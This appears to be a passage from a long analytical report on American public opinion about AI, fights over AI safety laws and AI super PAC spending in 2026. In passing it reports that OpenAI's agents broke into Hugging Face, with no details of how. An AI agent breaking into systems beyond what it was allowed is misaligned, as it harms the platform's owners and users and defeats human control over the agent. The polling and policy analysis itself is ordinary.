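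The steadiest majority view is that AI is developing too fast. In February, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said much the same to AP-NORC in late September. Pew offered a "not sure" answer, which 16% chose, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll took a position. The additional answers in the AP-NORC poll were "about right" and "too slow", so people who were unsure don't appear to have been hiding opposition to AI.

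### What the worry is about

Anthropic paid for the largest survey on this subject, in which YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the results as the first Anthropic Public Record. YouGov showed respondents 20 possible harms, asked which ones concerned them personally, and then had them rate each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, so the totals include people who were only somewhat worried.

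Respondents worried most often about job loss (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Each of the other 17 harms worried at least a quarter of respondents but fewer than half. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism ranked above AI "going rogue", the item closest to what many safety researchers fear most.

Anthropic is a party to several of these disputes and has an interest in how the public sees them. The ranking doesn't obviously favor the company, since only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The sample is a bigger concern. The margin of error is only 0.6 points, but YouGov drew respondents from an opt-in panel, where careless box-ticking would inflate the least common worries most. The finding that every harm worries at least a quarter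 of Americans is therefore less reliable than the order of the top worries.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey released on 30 September, found that 52% of adults were more concerned about misuse, in which humans use AI to harm humanity. Another 33%, or nearly 90 million people, were more concerned about loss of control, in which autonomous AI agents do so. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

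Fewer than half of people in the Public Record worried about AI going rogue, but the questions differ too much for the later 73% to show that alarm grew sharply. People who agree that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival are accepting only a weak claim, and a question about one danger draws more worry than a list of 20 from which people pick the ones that concern them. A rise is quite possible, but showing it would require asking the same question twice.

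Worry about jobs appears in every poll that mentions them. In June, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In March, 70% told Quinnipiac that they expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year before. People are much less worried about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar rise on Gallup's question, from 20% to 27% in a year.

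People also suspect the companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and 78% said they were doing so to give themselves more power. But 71% also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

These worries match the controversies only partly, at best. The Pentagon dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the public does worry about surveillance. The Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings were about systems escaping human control, which ranks lower. The two most common fears are job loss and people forgetting how to think, but no prominent safety controversy of 2026 was mainly about either. Distrust of AI companies is the clearest match, because nearly every safety dispute is ultimately about whether to believe a company.

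Experts' concerns also differ from the public's, but experts are not always more alarmed. In 2024 Pew surveyed the general public and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public, and 39% expected fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. The two groups were about equally worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Most of these experts build or study AI systems and are not safety campaigners. On loss of control, a safety researcher's views may well be closer to those of the worried public than to those of the average conference speaker.

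### Children and data centres

The effect of chatbots on children touches people's lives more directly than model testing does. When Anthropic asked which areas the government should take an active part in, child safety came second at 52%, behind privacy at 56%, and no other area had majority support. In March, Quinnipiac found that 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. That was a larger majority than for daily life or health care. Quinnipiac's 2025 release had already reported that Americans largely shared a concern about AI's effect on the youngest generation.

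The available figures can't show how much of this concern comes from parents' and teachers' own experience and how much from press reports of children being harmed. Few adults use chatbots in the ways those stories describe. In Pew Research Center's February poll, 10% said they used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

People also worry about AI data centres near their homes. In Quinnipiac's March poll, adults opposed having one in their own community by 65% to 24%, with a majority opposed in every group polled. Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, and 72% said electricity costs were part of theirs, 64% said water use and 41% said noise. Among supporters, 77% mentioned jobs.

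None of the three reasons Quinnipiac offered concerns whether AI systems are safe, so people who opposed a data centre because they feared AI itself could show this only by choosing none of them. Still, nearly half of all adults (72% of 65%) opposed a local data centre and cited electricity costs as a reason, which is a strong result for a household worry.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, write that data centres were prominent in major races before the November midterm elections. AI therefore entered the campaign largely through an issue that safety researchers rarely discuss. Opponents of a data centre can lobby a planning board and picket the site, options that people who fear extinction lack. Data centre opponents are uncertain allies for safety campaigners, because a company could satisfy many of them by paying for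 its own power station without changing how it tests its models.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

Gallup's best-known question measures priority about as strictly as a poll can. Each month, interviewers phone a random sample of adults and ask what they think is the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. Respondents can name more than one problem, so people who put AI second can still mention it. In July, the answers of 1,200 adults added up to 133%.

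Gallup (2026) has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which would also include complaints about phones or social media. The table compares that category's share with those of four other problems. Figures for the two surveys after July come from Gallup's running record.

| 2026 survey | Technology | Environment | War in the Middle East | Immigration | Government and poor leadership |
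|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| February | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | 20% | 29% |
| March | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 28% |
| April | 1% | 1% | 8% | 11% | 28% |
| May | under 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 8% | 26% |
| June | under 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 26% |
| July | under 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 12% | 28% |
| First survey after July | 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
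| Second survey after July | 1% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 30% |

Under 0.5% of 1,200 people is fewer than six. The rise to 1% after July may reflect the summer's events, but about six extra answers would be enough to produce it, and the same rise in April reversed a month later.

Gallup may have counted some worry about AI under other categories. A truck driver who expects self-driving vehicles to take his job could have answered "unemployment", which 1% named in July, and an unusual answer about AI may have gone into "other", which accounted for 4%. Even if all of those people had AI in mind, the total would be only about 6%. A more serious possibility is that some of the 28% who blamed the government were thinking of its failure to control AI companies. That can't be ruled out from Gallup's categories, but there is no particular reason to think many were.

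An issue can also be well known or heavily regulated and still score low on this question, which measures only what bothers people most. In April, when 76% of adults had heard a lot about the war with Iran, only 8% named war in the Middle East as the country's most important problem. The environment, which has its own federal agency and half a century of law behind it, scored about as low as technology all year.

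Polls nearer the midterm elections had similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in late October. *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (YouGov, 2026), from the same month, reports that inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years and had never ranked higher. Both results cover only the top issues, so AI could have ranked well below them and still mattered to a few million voters.

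For AI to change many votes, voters would also need to think one party would handle it better, but in AP-NORC's September poll 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but his general unpopularity probably accounts for part of that.

The prompted questions give a very different impression. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim of government policy, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac that establishing guardrails for AI was very important. Respondents were presumably sincere, but they could rate every item on the list as important, and neither poll made them choose between AI and lower grocery prices.

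### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

The share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll to 53% in its September poll, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the heads of leading companies called for slower development. The margin of error for the difference between two such polls is nearly five points, so they could have missed a real rise of two or three points, but not a large one.

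Other polls also show little change. Almost the same share of respondents said AI was moving too fast in Pew's February poll as in AP-NORC's September poll, and the small rise in pessimism that Reuters/Ipsos found in September was within the margin of error.

One explanation is that most people had made up their minds before the summer, so bad news about AI mostly confirmed what they already thought. The big change in Quinnipiac's polls came between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share of people without an opinion shrank to 11%. But a steady total doesn't prove that individuals' opinions are steady, as Converse's repeated interviews showed, and Quinnipiac can't track individuals because it interviews different people each time.

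According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it stood at 46%. Over the same period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The summer's events could similarly have moved people's opinions on harm in opposite directions without changing the total.

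Another explanation is that people hardly noticed. This fits the Hugging Face break-in, which was hard to follow, better than the September calls for a slowdown, which probably reached at least half of adults in some form. But people who only saw a headline about extinction may not have thought about it enough to change their opinions before Quinnipiac polled them.

The result probably stayed flat mainly because Quinnipiac asked about harm in people's "day-to-day lives". A break-in at a software platform does most people no visible harm, and a warning about catastrophe within a decade isn't about daily life. A respondent could have become much more afraid of humans losing control of AI over the summer and still given the same answer in September as in March. People who already expected more harm than good also had no way to say that they now expected far more harm.

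More specific questions seem to detect changes that broad ones miss. Workers' fear of losing their own jobs to technology rose by seven points in the year to September, while responses to Pew's excited-or-concerned question hardly changed in the year to June. Nobody had used Quinnipiac's wording to ask about human survival before the summer, so the 73% has no baseline. If Quinnipiac repeats the question in 2027, the result will be much more informative about the effect of safety controversies than another result from the good-versus-harm question.

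### Who worries most

Frequent AI users worry less about AI than other people do. In the Anthropic survey, 54% of those who used AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. For worry about people losing the ability to think for themselves, the figures were 46% and 62%. The Economist/YouGov poll found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults.

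Using AI may reduce worry, or people who worry less may be more willing to try it. Anthropic suspects that the low worry among the heaviest AI users, the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home, reflects the outlook of early adopters. Still, 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI. The heaviest users were much less likely than others to want AI development slowed or stopped, but 74% of them wanted the government involved, about the same share as everyone else.

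To tell whether using AI changes people's opinions, a pollster would have to follow the same people as they took it up. The Annenberg Public Policy Center comes closer than most by asking the same core questions twice in 2026, of 1,330 adults in late winter and 1,320 in the summer, and breaking down the answers by how much people use AI. But the groups are small. A group that made up a quarter of the sample would have a margin of error of about 7 points with Annenberg's design effect, so its opinion would have to move by about 10 points between the waves to stand out from chance.

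Self-described knowledge of AI is related to worry differently than use is. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was slightly less likely to expect more harm than good from AI (54% against 61%) and more likely to be very excited about it (12% against 3%). People who think they know the subject seem to have stronger feelings of both kinds. If Converse was right that only an issue public acts on an issue, the people most likely to write to Congress about AI disagree about it.

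Democrats are more worried than Republicans, and the gap seems to be widest where the question has become political. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, at a time when President Trump was arguing against a slowdown. The parties gave similar answers when asked whether keeping AI under human control should be a priority. In the Anthropic survey, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were worried about job loss. The reversal in the Rutgers figures is roughly what Zaller would expect after a Republican administration began promoting fast AI development, though it began before most of the controversies discussed here.

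Younger adults use AI the most and are, on several measures, the most pessimistic about it. In Pew's February poll, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. In a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) instead found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that familiarity with AI might explain this. Quinnipiac polled by telephone and CBS through YouGov's online survey, and subgroup figures are unreliable in both. Quinnipiac's result is more consistent with Pew's and with the Gallup and Bentley poll, in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good.

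Americans worry more about AI than people in most other countries do. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, the median share who were more concerned was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States. Italy matched the American figure, and South Korea was lowest at 16%. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a 2025 Gallup survey of about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries. Worldwide, people most often named the economy as the most important problem, while Americans most often named politics.

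Italians are as concerned about AI as Americans are, which makes it harder to attribute American concern to safety controversies. The United States has the leading AI companies and most of the public disputes about them. Italy has neither, although its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023.

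## Whether the public follows fights over AI regulation

The public has fewer chances to notice a fight over an AI bill than an incident such as a break-in, which happens on a particular day. A bill takes months, and its text may change several times before a vote. The arguments concern definitions and thresholds, such as how much a company must spend on training a model before a rule covers it. Both sides also have lobbyists, coalitions and pollsters, so most published polling on a bill comes from groups that want it to pass or fail.

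### California and New York

In 2024 California nearly enacted the first American law on catastrophic risks from AI. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans against disasters such as attacks on power grids. The American Prospect explains that it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of industry practice if its model caused harm or imminently threatened to.

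Google, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed the bill. Its co-sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic objected at first, won amendments, and then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. Both chambers passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He thought it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

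A year later Newsom signed a successor by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, rather than mandating safeguards as SB 1047 would have. New York's RAISE Act, which state assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote, also requires major developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

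### Washington and Brussels

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow the United States in its competition with China. According to PolitiFact, 260 state lawmakers from both parties and all 50 states opposed the moratorium in a letter. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025).

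The idea came back within months, when House leaders considered attaching it to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that the order relied on legal challenges and withholding federal grants from states that did not comply.

In 2026 members of Congress tried to combine the override of state AI laws with federal safety rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft on 4 June. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of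 advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A Senate draft from September went further on safety. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that bill, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates attacked it.

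The European Union's dispute was about when to apply its AI rules. The AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Digital rights campaigners objected to the delay.

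### What the polls show about awareness

No published poll appears to have asked people whether they had already heard of any of these laws or bills. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), Michael Toscano and Grant Bailey write that Americans were unaware of the moratorium when the House passed it. This is plausible, but they give no figures, and the institute had criticised the moratorium.

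Pollsters usually tell respondents about the measure instead. In December 2025, about a week after Trump signed his order, Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters about it for the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The question began "As you may know" and described the order. In response, 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws, 24% said they should not, and 18% were not sure.

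Of the same voters, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the best-known executive in the AI industry. So at least a quarter of voters took a side on who should regulate AI but had no opinion of him. People can reasonably hold a view on states' powers without recognising Altman, but these voters probably weren't following the order closely.

Some polls were taken before the public had anything to follow. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, published surveys from Obernolte's and Trahan's districts that ended on 20 May, two weeks before the two representatives' draft came out. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell, 2026) covers a May poll in which 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% were opposed. Trump had not yet signed the order, and the 82% supported vetting in general, just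 as most adults want guardrails for AI.

Opinion on the moratorium was fairly consistent across polls. Toscano and Bailey's survey, which put a one-sentence question to 763 voters, found 55% opposed and 18% in favour. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports 59% opposed, and Mahoning Matters reports that 25% in the same poll were in favour. When the Institute for Family Studies asked about using the defence bill, 57% were opposed and 19% in favour. All these pollsters were working for opponents of the idea, but Toscano and Bailey's short question left little room to sway respondents.

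Even so, people don't necessarily prefer state regulation. In a 2024 California poll by business groups likely to support the moratorium, 51% said AI safety policy was best handled federally and 25% said by states. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Lobbyists for a federal override can therefore cite a public preference for national rules, though their opponents can cite public reluctance to stop states from acting in the meantime.

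### The rival polls on SB 1047

Polls on SB 1047 show how much the description of a bill can change the results. The bill's supporters and opponents polled Californians within months of each other and got opposite answers.

On the supporters' side, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) questioned 800 likely voters in May. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, questioned 1,000 Californians in July. On the opponents' side, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) covered 1,005 likely voters whom his firm interviewed in August for the California Chamber of Commerce.

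In September AIPI tried to settle the matter by writing the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. It published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The table compares what respondents read in each poll.

| Poll, 2024 | Case for the bill | Case against the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Testing before release, "reasonable safeguards", danger to the power grid and from biological weapons | None | 77% | Not published |
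| AIPI, July | Safety tests, liability for catastrophic harm, danger from cyberattacks and biological weapons | "Fear mongering", "red tape", companies leaving California, harm to small developers | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | None | A new state agency, "small startup companies" paying "tens of millions of dollars in fines", "state bureaucrats", lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Safety protocols and audits, danger from cyberattacks and biological weapons | Harm to open-source AI, power concentrated in a few companies | 62% | 25% |

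Support for the bill was 49 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in David Binder's. A plurality of the Chamber's respondents opposed the bill, but not a majority, even though they had just read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

The other polls also included versions of the fines, the new agency and the threat of companies leaving, so these may not explain the difference in support. AIPI's July respondents read that companies might leave and that small developers would suffer, and 59% still supported the bill. The question that AIPI wrote with Ball mentioned a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and 62% supported the bill. The agency did reduce support somewhat, since only 53% of July respondents backed creating it, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures.

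The two remaining differences are that only the Chamber's question used harsher language, with "bureaucrats" giving "orders" to small start-ups, and only it gave no reason for the bill. Respondents never read that SB 1047 was about safety or that anyone feared a catastrophe. This omission probably mattered more than any single phrase, though these polls can't prove it. "Small startup companies" was also misleading, because few start-ups can spend $100 million on training a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of companies covered among several points that opponents misdescribed.

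The joint poll provides a cleaner comparison because the same 1,018 voters answered every question. They supported the bill by 62% to 25% after reading the first description. After reading longer arguments from both sides, they agreed more with the supporters by 54% to 28%. When the question also named people and groups on each side, including Elon Musk in favour and Nancy Pelosi against, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead fell from 37 points to 15 within one interview, but some of the drop may come from the change in wording, since the later questions asked which side voters agreed with more rather than whether they supported the bill.

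### What such polls are good for

If voters had been following SB 1047, a paragraph from a pollster would not have moved their answers so far. In AIPI's July survey, 38% of respondents were not sure whether state legislators should vote for the bill. Yet 60% called it just right when they had to choose between too aggressive, just right and not aggressive enough, apparently with no "not sure" option. Many of them must have had no settled view of the bill.

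A national poll for the Economic Security Project (2024), whose California branch co-sponsored the bill, described the bill in a paragraph and then asked for an opinion "based on what you've heard about this bill". That paragraph was probably all that most people outside California had heard about it.

These polls are more useful as previews of how the public might respond to a campaign. The Chamber's question resembles an advertisement against the bill, and David Binder's resembles one for it. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators worry about what inattentive voters would think if an opponent later told them about a vote. A legislator reading all four polls would learn that either side could win over a good share of the public by speaking first. In AIPI's July survey, though, 47% said a representative's support for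 the bill would not affect their vote.

The pollsters' intended audience was small. The Chamber promoted its result just before the final votes and got it into Politico's newsletter on California politics before publishing the full question.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Most AI campaign money in 2026 came through two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that it received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

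Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the group's non-profit arm on the condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Koltai, of the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI, so voters often had no way of knowing it was involved. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". The Gober ad's closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China", as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Public First's groups did the same, with ads that seemed to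 support or criticise Trump depending on the audience.

In most districts, the two networks had little to gain from a debate about AI safety. An ad about Trump moves more votes than one about model testing, and a grateful winner can help with an AI bill later. This resembles what Culpepper called quiet politics, except that the companies influenced legislators through highly visible advertising on other subjects.

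### Alex Bores

The exception was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Bores ran on his record of regulating AI. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks, while Rogelberg, who includes other safety groups, counts $27 million. A House district has about 770,000 residents, so the larger figure is about $35 per person.

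Many of the attacks on Bores avoided the subject of regulation. Wright, a CNN reporter, describes an ad that linked him to immigration raids through his former employer Palantir, although one of Palantir's founders was a backer of the group behind the ad. His supporters, by contrast, made the spending against him an issue. Fortune (2026) reports that three of the five commercials in one break during a June debate were about Bores. In one of them, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors".

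Schattschneider expected the losing side to draw more people into a fight, but in this case Leading the Future did much of that for Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concludes that industry money made AI a more visible issue for voters. Public First's chair, Brad Carson, said in NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) that AI had made Bores "a national star".

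It is not known how many Manhattan voters understood the dispute. AARP (2026), the lobby for older Americans, asked 416 Democrats aged 50 and over in the district which of eleven issues mattered most to their vote. AI was not on the list, and 49% chose threats to democracy. Emerson College Polling (2026) surveyed likely primary voters in mid-May and found Bores at 20%, two points behind Micah Lasher, another assembly member, with 32% undecided.

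The effect of the money is just as hard to see. Early in the race, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* compared private polls from the two networks. Public First's poll put Bores at 20% and Leading the Future's put him at 11%. If Public First's poll was right, his support had not changed by mid-May after months of heavy spending, but if Leading the Future's was right, it had nearly doubled while that network was attacking him.

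Lasher won with 39%, and Bores came second. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised after his victory to pursue much the same regulation, so the result was not a vote against regulating AI. It also doesn't show that supporting regulation wins votes, because Lasher had other advantages. Hochul and the retiring congressman endorsed him, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Both leading candidates promised stricter rules, so voters could hardly use the race to choose between AI policies.

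Leading the Future's spending may still have influenced other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them about what will happen if they regulate AI without consulting the industry. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores similarly warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers. Any such effect is hard to observe, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

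### After the primary

The industry's record elsewhere is less impressive than it looks. CNBC counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with one defeated and two yet to face voters. But AI super PACs mostly supported incumbents, who usually win anyway.

Before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Fear of voters may not be the whole explanation, because spending on safe seats is also a cheap way to win the goodwill of people who will certainly be in Congress.

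In the biggest exception, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, including those supported by the pro-safety side, which suggests that the losses reflected a bad night for Republicans more than voters' views on AI regulation.

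Democrats had also planned to test the issue directly with a $4 million purchase of AI-themed ads in four closely fought House districts, Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*. Even if all four Republican incumbents lost, it would be difficult to separate the effect of the ads from everything else that hurt Republicans that year. The best evidence on priorities points to a modest effect at most. Rogelberg reports that in a survey of more than 6,000 people by the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

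### Did low attention favour industry?

If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do well on rules that few voters follow. The European delay fits his argument best. Large companies asked for more time on a technical matter, and the Commission proposed to grant it, with no sign that the wider public had noticed.

SB 1047 only partly fits this pattern. The companies lost in the legislature, where lawmakers had heard from lobbyists for months, and won when a single governor vetoed the bill. KQED found that Silicon Valley's lobbyists mostly kept their objections to California's AI bills that year inside Sacramento, but fought SB 1047 with open letters, as Schattschneider would expect of a losing side. SB 53 then gave the industry a milder law, but it also gave safety campaigners a kind of law California hadn't had before.

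The moratorium's defeat counts against Culpepper's argument that quiet politics favours business. Hardly anyone outside politics seems to have been following the moratorium, and much of the industry wanted it, but it lost by 99 votes to 1. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes an appeal with more than 60,000 supporters, which is fewer than one American adult in 4,000. Business has the advantage in quiet politics when it is the only organised group involved, but here state lawmakers stood to lose their powers and Common Sense Media led a coalition of 77 organisations against the moratorium.

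Arnold's argument offers another explanation for the lopsided vote. Senators may have expected the moratorium to be unpopular once an opponent described it in an ad, particularly one about children and chatbots. If so, the polls showing opposition to the moratorium mattered as a forecast of public anger, even though few people were angry yet.

No bill clearly changed because the general public found out about it. Anthropic's draft changed after the leak, but the objections came from safety advocates, and most voters had no reason to read a story about licensing AI evaluators. The fight over data centres is the closest case of one that became widely known. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. The companies had plenty of money and expertise there too, but voters made the decision, and they were thinking about their electricity bills.

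## Whether low public attention makes AI governance undemocratic

Legislators, governors and lobbyists settled most of the fights over AI rules in front of a small audience, and the results bind everyone. Whether that is undemocratic depends on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules that bind everyone need public authorisation beforehand or public accountability afterwards.
2. The public can authorise rules, or hold people to account for them, only if it notices the main decisions.
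3. On AI safety, the public mostly does not notice them.
4. So the rules on AI safety lack democratic legitimacy.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one of its premises. It also applies to decisions not to regulate. If Californians' inattention makes SB 53 undemocratic, it makes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 equally undemocratic, so neither side in those fights can use the argument against only the other.

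One reason to doubt that low public attention makes AI governance undemocratic is that the same argument would condemn many other rules. Hardly anyone keeps up with the rules on lift inspections or food additives, yet few people think they are illegitimate. A defender of the argument can reply that those rules serve aims the country settled long ago, whereas the first AI laws determine who may take risks on everyone else's behalf. This reply is good for laws about catastrophic risk but weak for procedural details such as filing deadlines.

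### Legitimacy from good results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) treats legitimacy as whatever gives people a moral duty to obey a collective decision even when they would have preferred another. He finds two sources of that duty in Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, through which decisions express their preferences. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems for citizens that they can't solve alone, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. Reckless AI development looks like such a problem, because a company that slows down on its own loses ground to its rivals.

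If good results can justify a rule, a rule that nobody noticed could still be legitimate. But Scharpf did not mean that experts could govern unchecked. He relied on arrangements such as constitutional rights, independent courts, public debate, and office holders who answer directly or indirectly to the voters to keep governments working for the common interest. On his account, citizens need not approve each rule beforehand, but somebody must still answer to them.

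Central banks are the usual example of successful delegation. Few people in Britain could explain the Bank of England's last decision on interest rates. But the elected government sets the inflation target, and the governor must write the chancellor a public letter when inflation misses it by more than a percentage point. Shoppers can also get a rough idea of how the Bank is doing from food prices.

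Delegation looks worse when the results are bad or fall on outsiders. Scharpf pointed out that in the 1990s the German central bank's interest rates could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. Scharpf (2012) described the euro crisis as a failure of output legitimacy, the kind that rests on results. His *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that average trust in the European Union fell from 57% to 33% between September 2007 and the end of 2012, while distrust rose from 32% to 57%. The recession probably explains much of the fall, but an institution that people accept only for its performance has little other claim to their support when it performs badly.

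Drug regulation offers an even better case for letting experts make decisions with little public attention. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of its safety while almost nobody outside the agency was paying attention. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Delegating these decisions to experts did not end public control. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because they thought it approved drugs too slowly, and the agency later opened faster routes for medicines against life-threatening illnesses. The activists were a small issue public, in Converse's sense, but they had the most at stake and knew which agency to blame.

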